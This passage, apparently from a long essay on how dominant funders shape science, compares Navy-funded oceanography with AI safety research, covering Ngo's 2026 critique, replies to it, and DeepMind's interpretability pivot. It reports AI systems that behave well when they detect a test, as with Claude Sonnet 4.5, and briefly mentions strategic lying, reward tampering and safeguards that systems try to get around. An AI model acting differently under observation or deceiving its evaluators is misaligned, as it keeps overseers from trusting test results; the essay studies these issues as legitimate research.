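In a review of *Science on a Mission*, the philosophers Watkins and Ohnesorge (2023) draw on the book to list six things that a dominant funder can influence: the questions scientists pursue, the way they picture their subject, who may see the data, which instruments exist, which policies scientists advocate, and how they later describe their own aims. The last makes the other five harder to judge. Several philosophers have argued that scientists' values may legitimately guide their decisions if those values are transparent and fit those of the people affected. That requires scientists to report their values accurately. Watkins and Ohnesorge reply that when one institution monopolizes a field's funding, ideological commitment or self-delusion can alter what scientists report. Many oceanographers, for instance, shared the Navy's anti-communism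 and may have taken its priorities for granted.

Researchers who say they only borrowed the funder's language may be mistaken, even if they are sincere. They are making one claim about what they did, which readers can confirm from their papers, and another about what they would have done with other money. They have no special knowledge of the second, and they have a motive to believe that they stayed in charge of their research. This applies wherever one funder dominates, including in AI safety.

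It also affects how to read confessions. The British professor who told Chubb and Watermeyer that basic science required lies about impact was making a seemingly discreditable admission that also flattered the speaker as a pure scientist in disguise. An oceanographer who joked about bluewashing was doing much the same. Someone who really has lied to win a grant may still be wrong to think that the grant left the research unchanged.

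A field can also change without anyone being mistaken about their own motives. Suppose 100 oceanographers choose their questions out of curiosity, and 50 study currents and sound while 50 study living things. The Navy funds 40 of the first group and 5 of the second, and the rest leave for other work. All 45 who remain can truthfully say that they followed their curiosity and that nobody told them what to study. Yet the share of biologists in the field has fallen from half to a ninth. Interviews with the 45 would not reveal this, so an investigator would have to count the people who applied for funding and were turned down.

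Testimony still has some value if the investigator considers when and why people gave it. The Woods Hole rebels complained at the time and harmed their careers by doing so, which makes their account of the Navy's influence more credible than praise collected at an anniversary decades later.

### How a false picture spreads

Since established scientists rarely change topic without a great deal of money, a dominant funder probably changes a field mainly through its new members, whose numbers can grow quickly. Kaiser reports that the number of new physics PhDs in the United States grew twice as fast in the post-war decades as the number in all other fields combined. If a field doubles in size every six years and nobody leaves, then after twelve years three-quarters of its members have never worked under the old arrangement and know it only from what older members tell them.

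An investigator can check whether recruitment is misleading people by asking recruits, a year after they arrive, what they expected to study and what they are studying. The investigator can also look at who leaves. If most of them questioned the group's direction, the group will become more confident in its account of itself without having learned anything. Funders' rules can also affect who does the research. Only US citizens could get clearance to see the Navy's classified data. Harald Sverdrup, the Norwegian director of Scripps, could not work on classified projects after members of his own faculty accused him of being a Nazi, and he eventually left the country and the field.

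Training then makes the funder's priorities look like the subject's own. The historian Stuart Leslie, whom *Science policy and the Cold War* quotes, wrote that the "requirements of the national security state" set the pattern for engineering education at MIT. Jouvenet says that the training of young oceanographers came to centre on the physics of the sea and the geophysics of the seafloor. An investigator can check for this by comparing reading lists and thesis titles from before and after the funder arrived, and by asking advanced students why the field's main questions are the main ones. Students who can give a scientific reason and name a serious question that the field has dropped have probably learned more than the official version, while those who can say only that everyone works on the main questions may have inherited a funder's preference without knowing it.

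Reviews of progress record the official version of a field's work as its history. The preface to the National Academy of Sciences' *50 Years of Ocean Discovery* (2000), a volume on the NSF's first half-century, says that the ONR sponsored "basic research as well as work relevant to the Navy". That wording separates the two, while Oreskes maintains that the Navy supported most of the basic research because it was relevant. A reader can test such a review by checking who commissioned it, whether it starts when the funding began or only when the work became respectable, and whether it mentions projects that failed or that funders refused. The funder's budget documents are a useful comparison because officials had to explain in them what the research was for, although they may have exaggerated its usefulness to protect it.

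Even a field's leaders can misjudge its condition. In 1966 George Woolard, the president of the American Geophysical Union, complained to the head of NASA that earth scientists had a history of reading too much into limited data. Oreskes points out that they were collecting more data than ever before. Much of it was secret, so Woolard was describing only what scientists could see. When a respected figure says that a field lacks evidence, someone should check whether the evidence exists but is inaccessible.

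Neglect is the hardest error to see from inside a field, since researchers do not usually list the questions they have forgotten. Outsiders often expose it by asking about something the field ought to know. In the early 1990s, as military money was running out, a group of oceanographers proposed to help establish whether the planet was warming by sending loud sounds across the oceans. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so they could use its speed to measure the oceans' temperature. Whale biologists and members of the public asked what the noise would do to marine mammals. One member of the public also doubted the project's stated purpose, writing that she was amazed anyone expected people to believe that the Navy was "suddenly concerned about global warming". The oceanographers had little evidence about the effects on marine mammals, because their field had hardly studied them. They dismissed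 the critics as scientifically ignorant and emotional, though some were marine biologists. A California court ruled against the oceanographers.

The oceanographers' surprise was a sign that their picture of the field was wrong. They thought of themselves as experts on the ocean, but for decades their expertise had been limited to the parts that mattered to submarines. An investigator can look for such a gap without waiting for a court case, starting with rejected proposals, especially those that reviewers praised but the funder declined as off-mission. Scientists in neighbouring fields can say which questions they have given up asking. If their lists overlap with the rejected proposals, and the field's own review articles mention none of these subjects, its researchers have probably mistaken the funder's interests for the limits of their subject.

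## How existential-risk arguments came to justify AI safety research

AI safety is much younger than oceanography, and most of the people who shaped it are still working and still arguing about what they did. Many of them said their research would make human extinction less likely. In August 2026, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argued in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) that much of this research had instead helped AI companies build more powerful systems. The essay drew long replies, some from people who do the kind of work he criticises.

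### Who pays for the work

Much AI safety research is done at the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Safety researchers there answer to an employer that provides their salaries, their computers and the models they study. Researchers outside the companies depend on money from charities, governments and a few rich donors. The largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

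Researchers dispute what counts as AI safety, so Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding depends on the definition used. Research councils and other foundations fund many studies of how to make AI systems reliable, and counting more of these studies makes the share smaller. To judge a particular group, it is more useful to ask whether it could carry on without its main funder.

The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague is one example. A would-be donor who commented on Ngo's essay estimated from public records that the group had received about $2 million, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more recently from Coefficient Giving. Jan Kulveit, one of its researchers, wrote that the group struggled to get funding between 2023 and 2025, but that its funding rose in 2026 and it is now growing reasonably fast. A group of that size with two main funders might survive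 losing one, but it would probably change as a result.

AI companies may also become important funders of outside researchers. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that controls OpenAI and owns a significant stake in it, already makes grants. One of Ngo's commenters imagined Anthropic giving away $5 billion in a year and expected the money to go to people with status or good connections. If company money came to dominate, outside researchers would depend on the firms whose safety claims they are supposed to check.

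Three changes in what the field favours show how hard it can be to recognize a funder fashion. Around the time of OpenAI's founding, when Open Philanthropy was becoming active in the field, researchers began to move from mathematical theory to experiments on neural networks. They were largely responding to evidence that neural networks were improving quickly. Ngo accepts the main prediction behind the change, that people could get close to human-level AI by scaling up known kinds of systems without first understanding intelligence, but he thinks researchers drew the wrong conclusions from it.

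"AI control" means designing safeguards that work even if an AI system tries to get around them. According to one commenter, the nonprofit Redwood Research took up the subject for reasons specific to its own view of the situation. The commenter says small grants from Coefficient Giving and short training programmes then pushed newcomers to start experiments within days, before they had understood those reasons. If this single account is right, Redwood chose the topic deliberately, but many who followed took it up because it was fashionable.

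The most recent change is towards using AI to do safety research, which Ngo says Anthropic has pursued hard over the past year. New evidence that AI systems have become capable enough to do much of the work prompted this change, but it doesn't settle whether the change makes anyone safer. A system that gets better at safety research will usually get better at AI research in general, so it may also bring dangerous systems sooner.

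### From removing confusion to predicting consequences

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, did much of the field's early theoretical work. Ngo recalls that in 2015 MIRI's Nate Soares described this work as guided by the question of what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Ngo also recalls a 2018 post in which a character speaking for MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky repeatedly warned readers not to draw direct links from the research to its possible applications. MIRI called this kind of work "deconfusion". Its researchers chose problems because nobody understood the basics, much as a curiosity-driven researcher would.

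MIRI still believed the stakes were enormous. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote its argument that the field should exist because an AI system given imperfect goals will probably have incentives that "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want". They add that people have defined AI safety by catastrophe for as long as the phrase has existed. So existential risk justified the field from the start. But MIRI did not claim to know how a particular theorem would make a catastrophe less likely.

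Someone can have good reasons to think that people should understand goal-directed machines before building powerful ones, and still have no idea whether this year's paper will help. According to Ngo, as effective altruism (a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited time and money) became more influential in the field, researchers increasingly defended individual projects by their expected consequences. The usual standard was that a project should advance alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) more than it advanced capabilities (what the systems can do). MIRI had treated this standard as a background consideration.

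Donors had a sensible reason to want such claims. A donor who wants to prevent the most harm per dollar has to compare projects, and "we are confused about this" gives little basis for comparison. But forecasting how much one project will lower the risk of extinction is at least as hard as making the predictions that British research councils once requested in impact statements. A researcher who could not honestly make such a forecast would have been at a disadvantage against a rival who could tell a confident story.

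Ngo bases this history on a few published texts and his own memory, and presents it as an impression. He also says that MIRI once intended to build advanced AI itself, because it believed nobody could make systems built by ordinary methods safe. That ambition is hard to reconcile with seeing MIRI as a place of detached inquiry. Comparing grant applications from 2015 and 2020 would better test when the reasons changed.

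### Arguments that fit almost any project

Ngo's central argument is that anyone can invent a story about how a project reduces existential risk. AI could develop in many ways, and nearly any work would help in some of them. Researchers who want a job, or just want to feel useful, can focus on the futures in which their work would help. They also have to guess what would have happened without them, and nobody can check the guess.

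According to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic had a usable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but held it back to avoid speeding up a race. Ngo praises this decision. Some commenters thought an early release might have been better, because Anthropic would have gained the public influence that OpenAI got instead. People can therefore cite existential risk to justify either releasing or withholding the same product, and they cannot test which choice would have been better.

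Ngo pays most attention to arguments about "overhangs". Suppose AI research slows down for several years while factories go on making chips. When research resumes, companies can use all those chips at once, and AI might go from harmless to dangerous in months instead of years. On this view, making progress early, while chips are scarce, is safer because the dangerous stage passes more slowly. Paul Christiano, who led much of the field's turn towards experiments, similarly argued that avoiding a certain training method would bring "faster and more abrupt change later".

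The argument holds only if something remains scarce. Ngo observes that people worried about AI found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other shortage would slow progress later. Chips were the last plausible shortage, but AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so companies were buying more chips too. He compares these arguments to an investor's plan to profit from a bubble and sell just before it bursts.

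One commenter defended a more careful version. Early progress may bring dangerous AI sooner, but there will be fewer chips at that point, so the most dangerous stage will still last longer than it otherwise would. This is coherent, but early progress also attracts money for more chips. The commenter conceded that this could undermine the argument and had not worked out by how much. An argument that depends on an unknown quantity like this can support almost any decision if someone assumes the right number.

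Ngo also blames the field for failing to challenge weak arguments, which he attributes to researchers' fear of criticising powerful people and their strong habit of assuming good faith. He includes himself in this criticism. He once voted down a post criticising the field's support for AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he feared it would alienate OpenAI. This closely resembles Meyer and Rowan's "logic of confidence and good faith", except that here colleagues as well as overseers extended the confidence.

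### When alignment research built chatbots

The training method Christiano defended is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind presented it as a first step towards scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges between them.

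Ngo says that the later steps mostly never happened, but the first step made language models much easier to sell. He describes something similar at each of the three companies. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, attracted researchers who cared about alignment, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Much of its code and design then went into ChatGPT, which one team member described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". In its paper on the chatbot Sparrow, DeepMind promised better alignment through human judgements, and the work later contributed to Gemini, its main commercial model. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

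In its first paper, Anthropic set out to make a language assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so the company was building a product to have something to align. Anthropic's researchers had argued that earlier alignment research had been speculative or confined to small problems, and that it was time to work on alignment directly because capable language models now existed.

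*Safetywashing*, a study that one of its authors described in reply to Ngo, adds a different kind of evidence. It checked whether models that score well on general ability also score well on tests that people call safety tests. They did on about half of the safety tests, including tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences. A laboratory could raise its scores on those tests just by building a more capable model. A funder should therefore ask for more than a better score on a test with "safety" in its name, although the finding doesn't reveal anyone's motives.

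Ngo claims that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a process he calls "pessimization", should not be trusted with great power. He does not claim that faster progress has been bad for the world, which he thinks nobody can calculate reliably. One critic replied that Ngo couldn't leave this calculation out. The people he accuses had said that faster progress was a downside worth accepting for other benefits, so he would need to weigh the downside against those benefits to show that they failed by their own standards.

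### How the people he criticises reply

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the fullest reply. He said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse. He agreed that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect, but thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero.

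Marks listed several ways in which current AI systems are better than they might have been. They could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also useful for tasks without a checkable answer, such as investigating another model's behaviour. Marks partly credited this to the decision to build AI from language models, which safety researchers had encouraged. Ngo answered that most of it was good luck.

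Marks also gave a scientific reason for starting with RLHF. Debate relies on human judgements too, so a researcher who tried it first and got good results would still need results from plain human feedback to tell whether the debating had helped. This is an ordinary reason for doing the simple experiment first, and it would apply even if nobody had wanted a chatbot.

Christiano has defended the same work in his own writing. He argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. Ngo countered with an OpenAI result in which people preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger. He understood the larger model to have learned only from examples. Beth Barnes pointed out that the small model had probably adapted to the tastes of the people rating it. Ngo later accepted that this might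 shrink the advantage considerably, but he still thought Christiano should have discussed the result.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the charity that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 4% risk that people will permanently lose control of AI in the next year, and a 15% risk over three years. He says he is joining because OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk if it acts well, and that outsiders should judge all AI companies by behaviour they can verify. Ngo objected that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to act with less integrity. Both men want outsiders to watch the companies closely, but they disagree about whether an insider can still speak freely.

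Geoffrey Irving, who helped bring language models to DeepMind, later moved to the British government's AI institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he wrote that safety research at AI companies improves safety but also speeds up AI development. He thought the arguments for doing such research were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

Two other exchanges weakened Ngo's case. A commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, had approved of an early paper that used RLHF to train a model to write summaries, because the researchers had measured how far they could push the method before it broke down. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time. He had also cited a 2020 paper on how language models improve with size as proof that Amodei would not hold back even research that plainly sped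 up AI. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim. He had worked at OpenAI and still got this wrong, which is a good reason for outsiders to be cautious about inferring motives from what a laboratory publishes.

### Telling decoupling from disagreement

Most of what Ngo describes is not decoupling, because the researchers said they would train language models with human feedback, then did so and published publicly available papers on it. He disputes whether the work served its stated purpose and whether that purpose was the researchers' real reason. Where a company called ordinary product development "alignment", the closest term is relabelling.

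The promised later stages of scalable oversight come closer to decoupling. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on the subject at OpenAI, and neither got very far. Researchers may have planned those stages and then honestly changed direction, or they may have kept citing them as the reason for the first stage while almost nobody worked on them, leaving a lasting gap between the description and the work. Determining which happened would require the teams' dated internal plans.

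Another commenter thought Ngo attributed too much to self-deception and too little to sincere disagreement. Some researchers expect AI systems to eventually do most of the alignment work, perhaps 90% of it. They can accept faster AI progress more easily because more capable systems will also be better at solving the problem. Others think improving the future if humanity survives matters more than raising the odds of survival, and they may also mind faster progress less. People who differ on such questions will choose different projects even if they are all honest.

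If a belief is sincere, it should change when the facts it depends on change. Ngo therefore wants people to say in advance which beliefs their decisions rest on, and to announce when they abandon one. For example, he argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, employees and other researchers could have responded much more easily when the company began to do so. Outsiders can at least check a stated reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster research would help avoid an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power, and concluded that the argument had been insincere. Altman may have changed his mind, but he would then have needed a new argument for going fast.

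Marks suggested that researchers ask themselves whether they would be glad for every AI company to have their results. The question should separate those who mainly want to make AI safer from those who mainly want their employer to win. His own answer was mixed. He publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work is routine or reveals how Anthropic trains its models. Some of it would also make models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues before releasing it.

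This test works badly for research that also increases capabilities. Christiano would pass because he published his work on RLHF, but publication also spread the method to every company. At a retreat in early 2023, members of Kulveit's group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room to work through a problem as people do on paper. They didn't write up any of these ideas, so a funder who counted publications would have found nothing to reward.

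### Who decides what counts as AI safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the trouble starts with how people in the field define it. Many researchers and organizations say that AI safety covers harm from AI in general, then treat it as mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems. This pushes work on bias, privacy or misinformation to the margins. Others define the field as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out philosophy and most policy research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include any project that "is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI, whatever the size of the harm or the method.

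Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety funders to be open to research that is not presented as reducing catastrophic or existential risk. They argue that two papers can report similar experiments on an existing model, with only one presenting them as a step towards controlling more powerful systems. Presenting them that way requires assuming that lessons from today's models will carry over to later ones. This may be true, but the experiments don't show it, and the people most likely to write it down are those who already believe that catastrophe is the main concern. A funder that looks for such statements in grant proposals will therefore be selecting applicants partly for holding that belief.

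Their own definition would create a similar pressure, because it depends on whether a project aims to reduce harm. A study of neural networks done purely out of curiosity would fall outside the field, even if its results later prevented an accident. To be included, the researcher would still have to claim a protective aim, though it could be a less dramatic one.

They also argue that a field organized around their definition would prevent more harm, and they support this by comparing imaginary research communities. The one that follows their definition ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, while the others rule some projects out before ranking the rest. The first community easily prevents more harm, but only if its members can rank projects well. Ngo complains that researchers bend this kind of estimate to suit themselves.

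In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published AI safety research. They searched two large academic databases for papers that mentioned AI together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected to 11 influential ones. The search closed on 1 November 2023. Of the 2,783 papers they found, 383 remained after they screened out those that were off topic, too specialized, or not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI.

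Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to keep a classifier from failing when some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system tampering with its own reward, and included the papers that discuss existential risk directly. Most papers on AI systems whose goals conflict with human preferences went into a separate group on lack of control. They conclude that AI safety continues older traditions of safety engineering and that nobody should identify it mainly with existential risk.

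The search probably shaped this result. "Robust" is a standard word in papers about noisy data, so a search for it will find many of them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out most papers that had not been peer reviewed, as well as forums such as LessWrong, where much of the argument about existential risk takes place. These omissions include much of the research that Ngo is writing about. The review therefore shows that a large body of safety research needs no appeal to extinction, but it cannot show how researchers funded to prevent extinction describe their work, or whether they describe it accurately.

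Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that a broader view of the field could also bring it more funding and support. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, was their own main funder, and British research councils provided further support. Someone who makes classifiers more reliable could truthfully describe the work to one funder as protection against everyday errors and to another as groundwork for controlling advanced AI. Both descriptions would be selective emphasis, as long as the second did not exaggerate how much the work would help.

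### What researchers want and what they write

Nobody appears to have published a survey comparing AI safety researchers' private reasons for choosing their projects with the reasons in their grant applications. The field has no equivalent of the interviews in which British and Australian academics admitted to inventing impact statements. Any claim that most safety researchers privately work from curiosity, or that most are sincerely trying to prevent extinction, is therefore a guess.

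The available evidence is a few personal accounts, mostly from people at AI companies, who did not have to write proposals to outside donors. Ngo says that closeness to money, prestige and power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Another OpenAI researcher remembers telling colleagues that WebGPT's supposed benefit to honesty was a poor reason for the project, which suggests the official reason did not convince everyone even then. These people chose to comment on an essay about self-deception, so they are unlikely to be typical.

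How researchers talk about existential risk can depend heavily on their audience. A person who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalls that the company guided researchers away from discussing existential risk in public. If asked, they were supposed to say that such alarm came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". It took months of internal argument to relax this rule. A DeepMind researcher who privately worried about extinction therefore had reason to hide it, even though someone applying to a donor concerned about extinction would have had reason to emphasise it. Investigators who assume that existential-risk framing always exaggerates the real motive would misread that DeepMind researcher.

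Silence is also hard to interpret, because someone who has agreed not to disparage a former employer may say nothing critical for years, whatever they think. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there. When Christiano joined the board, readers of his statement asked whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. He said he had signed the standard one and had not addressed it publicly before.

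Motives can also shift without anyone noticing. Kulveit argues that people rarely decide to do harm for money. Instead, their beliefs shift until the well-paid work seems acceptable or even helpful, and being intelligent only helps them justify it better. If he is right, researchers surveyed about their reasons would give honest but wrong answers. To detect the shift, a survey would have to question the same people repeatedly, starting before they took the job or grant, and include those who turned it down.

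## Interpretability research: applying the tests to curiosity-driven safety work

Few AI safety groups have said publicly what they hoped their research would achieve, what they spent their time on and why they stopped. A Google DeepMind team working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, did so in December 2025, when it abandoned the goal it had been known for. Its account is a good case for the tests. But it is the team's own version of events, so an investigator would also want the plans the team wrote at the time.

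### Why the subject attracts both the curious and the worried

Engineers choose how a neural network will learn, but not what it learns. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody can simply read those numbers to see why it gives a particular answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces attempts to look inside networks back to the 1980s and earlier. In the 2010s, for example, researchers who inspected text-processing networks one neuron at a time found some that tracked quotation marks and others that tracked the length of a line. Nobody had trained the networks to do this, and discoveries like these draw curious people to the subject.

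People who worry about catastrophe have another reason to look inside AI systems. A dangerous system might behave well whenever it detects a test, so its internal workings might reveal a danger that its behaviour would not. Amodei credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open up neural networks and understand their parts. Olah had a safety argument for this work by 2019, when the forum user evhub described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

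Some researchers are motivated by both safety and curiosity. David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, describes three goals for his laboratory: catching AI systems that deceive people, helping people learn from AI, and answering scientific questions such as what thinking is. An experiment on how a model stores a fact could serve all three.

### What the team did in 2024

Google DeepMind's interpretability team originally aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team hoped this would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, go well. But a footnote adds that the team's "main focus in practice was on getting closer to general deep understanding".

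For much of 2024 the team pursued this through sparse autoencoders. As a network processes text, it represents its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number usually doesn't correspond to a single concept, because networks seem to store more concepts than they have numbers. One number might be high for both legal language and the names of rivers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and then tries to rebuild the activations from those features. In its basic form it works like this:

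f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, f is the list of features and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training finds the values of W, b, D and c. In the last line, the first term penalizes reconstruction errors, the second penalizes heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. If the method works, each feature corresponds to one idea, which a person can identify by reading the texts that activate it.

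The team measured progress by how accurate the reconstruction was for a given number of active features. It found designs that scored better but did not know how much a better score mattered. Suppose a model keeps 90% of its performance when the reconstruction replaces its real activations, and a new design raises this to 93%. Whatever a safety researcher is looking for could still be in the missing 7%. The team also noticed that larger autoencoders picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error was not just noise.

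Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it asked what the autoencoders could be used for. It had predicted that a classifier built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make models forget things also went poorly. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a particular person. Simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew what concept they wanted to find.

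The team therefore cut back its work on autoencoders, which it thought were useful, but not enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) says DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a network's internal mechanisms. The team itself described a narrower decision about autoencoders, followed by a broader change of course over the year.

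### Checking research on proxy tasks

The team now wants researchers to begin with a theory of change, a stated chain of steps from a piece of work to the good it is meant to do. Researchers then choose a goal along that chain, which the team calls a North Star, and a proxy task, an objective task they can attempt on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. The team considers a proxy task good if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

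Its main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well during them. A small team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. Subtracting the difference as the model ran made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and bad behaviour rose to about 8%. The long-term goal is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and doing so in Sonnet was the proxy task. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, despite years of research on them.

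A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which could pass a test and miss every strategic lie. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In the Sonnet case, a subtraction that simply made the model behave worse would also have raised the rate of bad behaviour. The DeepMind team mentions this possibility and doubts that it happened, but the 8% figure alone can't exclude it.

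The team still allows curiosity-driven research, which it calls exploratory, with three limits. Researchers should start in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future systems in important ways and is likely to produce interesting results whichever theory of change proves right. Real cases of models deceiving people qualify, but very small models generally do not. Researchers should also set a time limit in advance, usually two weeks. At the end, they should look for a proxy task that validates their findings, and if they can't find one, they should move on or extend the deadline once.

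During an exploratory project on why models make things up, two trainees came across the features that indicate whether a model knows about someone. To check the finding, they artificially strengthened the features. This could make a model invent facts about people it did not know, or claim ignorance about people it did. The trainees chose this test after making the discovery, which the team permits. Choosing a test late makes it easier to pick one that the finding will pass, and the team admits that there are many ways to disrupt how readily a model says "I don't know". The team found this result convincing because the trainees had searched for the features without reference to refusals to answer.

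Lindsey's approach is looser. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result, but not very helpful along the way. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and found a pattern of activations that seemed to correspond to it. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team accepts that demanding a proxy task at the start might have ended this project. They think Lindsey can relax the limits because he has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, advantages most researchers lack.

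### The argument over curiosity

The Google DeepMind post about the change of course drew a long forum discussion. In a comment there, Ngo, whose essay on the field came eight months later, objected more to the reasoning than to the projects. He wrote that thinking about theories of change and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

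A funder who insisted on a theory of change might well have turned both of them away. But they are famous successes, like Capecchi, and a funder has to choose among applicants before knowing who will succeed. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it. The team claims, though, that researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they find it the most appealing.

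Rohin Shah, who also works at DeepMind, replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from incremental work. Ngo had called such work "marginalist", but he came to regret the word because it covered both work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and engineering that makes models somewhat safer without explaining them. Ngo wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know in advance whether it had worked. Shah answered that this "engineering" includes much of what most people call science, and that he expects it to reduce the risk substantially.

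Shah's position is more attractive if safety measures fail independently. Suppose developers have five safeguards, each of which stops half of all dangerous failures. If they fail independently, together they stop about 97%. If one trick gets a system past all five, they stop only half, and adding a sixth of the same kind doesn't help. In that case, somebody probably has to understand why the trick works.

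Wei Dai, who was arguing for a pause in AI development as early as 2004, had a different objection. He agreed that curiosity drives discovery, but suspected that it had also driven the AI progress that put humanity in danger, so he was reluctant to encourage more people to follow their curiosity, even in safety research. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field became dangerous when researchers put that aim on hold to pursue measurable performance. He admitted that explanations like this are easy to fit to the past.

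Interpretability's record gives Dai's worry some support. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing improvements it has led to, including a record-setting image classifier from 2013 and better designs for a type of language model. These examples are good evidence that the research is useful, but the improvements made AI systems more capable, and a donor worried about extinction may not want to pay for that.

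Dan Hendrycks, the co-author of the 2025 critique, thanked Nanda for changing course openly when most people do it quietly. He then criticized the field for staying attached to the approach for so long, blaming a "genius worship culture" around Olah, and said the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. This was not just hindsight, since he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. But research can be worth trying even when it is likely to fail. A 10% chance of making AI reliably safe would still justify assigning some researchers to it. Hendrycks therefore has a stronger case that too many people worked on the approach than that nobody should have.

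Bau replied at an interpretability workshop that month with the story of Galileo. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal distant ships hours before anyone could see them by eye. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which Bau says he had no practical reason to do, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been thinking about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text.

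Bau tells the story to defend curiosity, but it is also an example of funding curiosity honestly. Galileo had already given the Senate a telescope that could spot ships, and his nights looking at Jupiter took nothing from the Senate. It would have been closer to bootlegging if he had promised the Senate a better telescope for its navy and spent the money on astronomy instead.

### What happened to both approaches in 2026

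The DeepMind team continued the kind of work it had recommended. Joshua Engels, a team member, posted summaries of two projects. One uses simple AI agents to look for differences in behaviour between models. The other found that most safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models seem to come from one stage of training. Neither project requires a full explanation of how a network works. The updates come from the "Language Model Interpretability team", a name that omits "mechanistic" and is consistent with the group's earlier statement that its new programme was broader than mechanistic interpretability.

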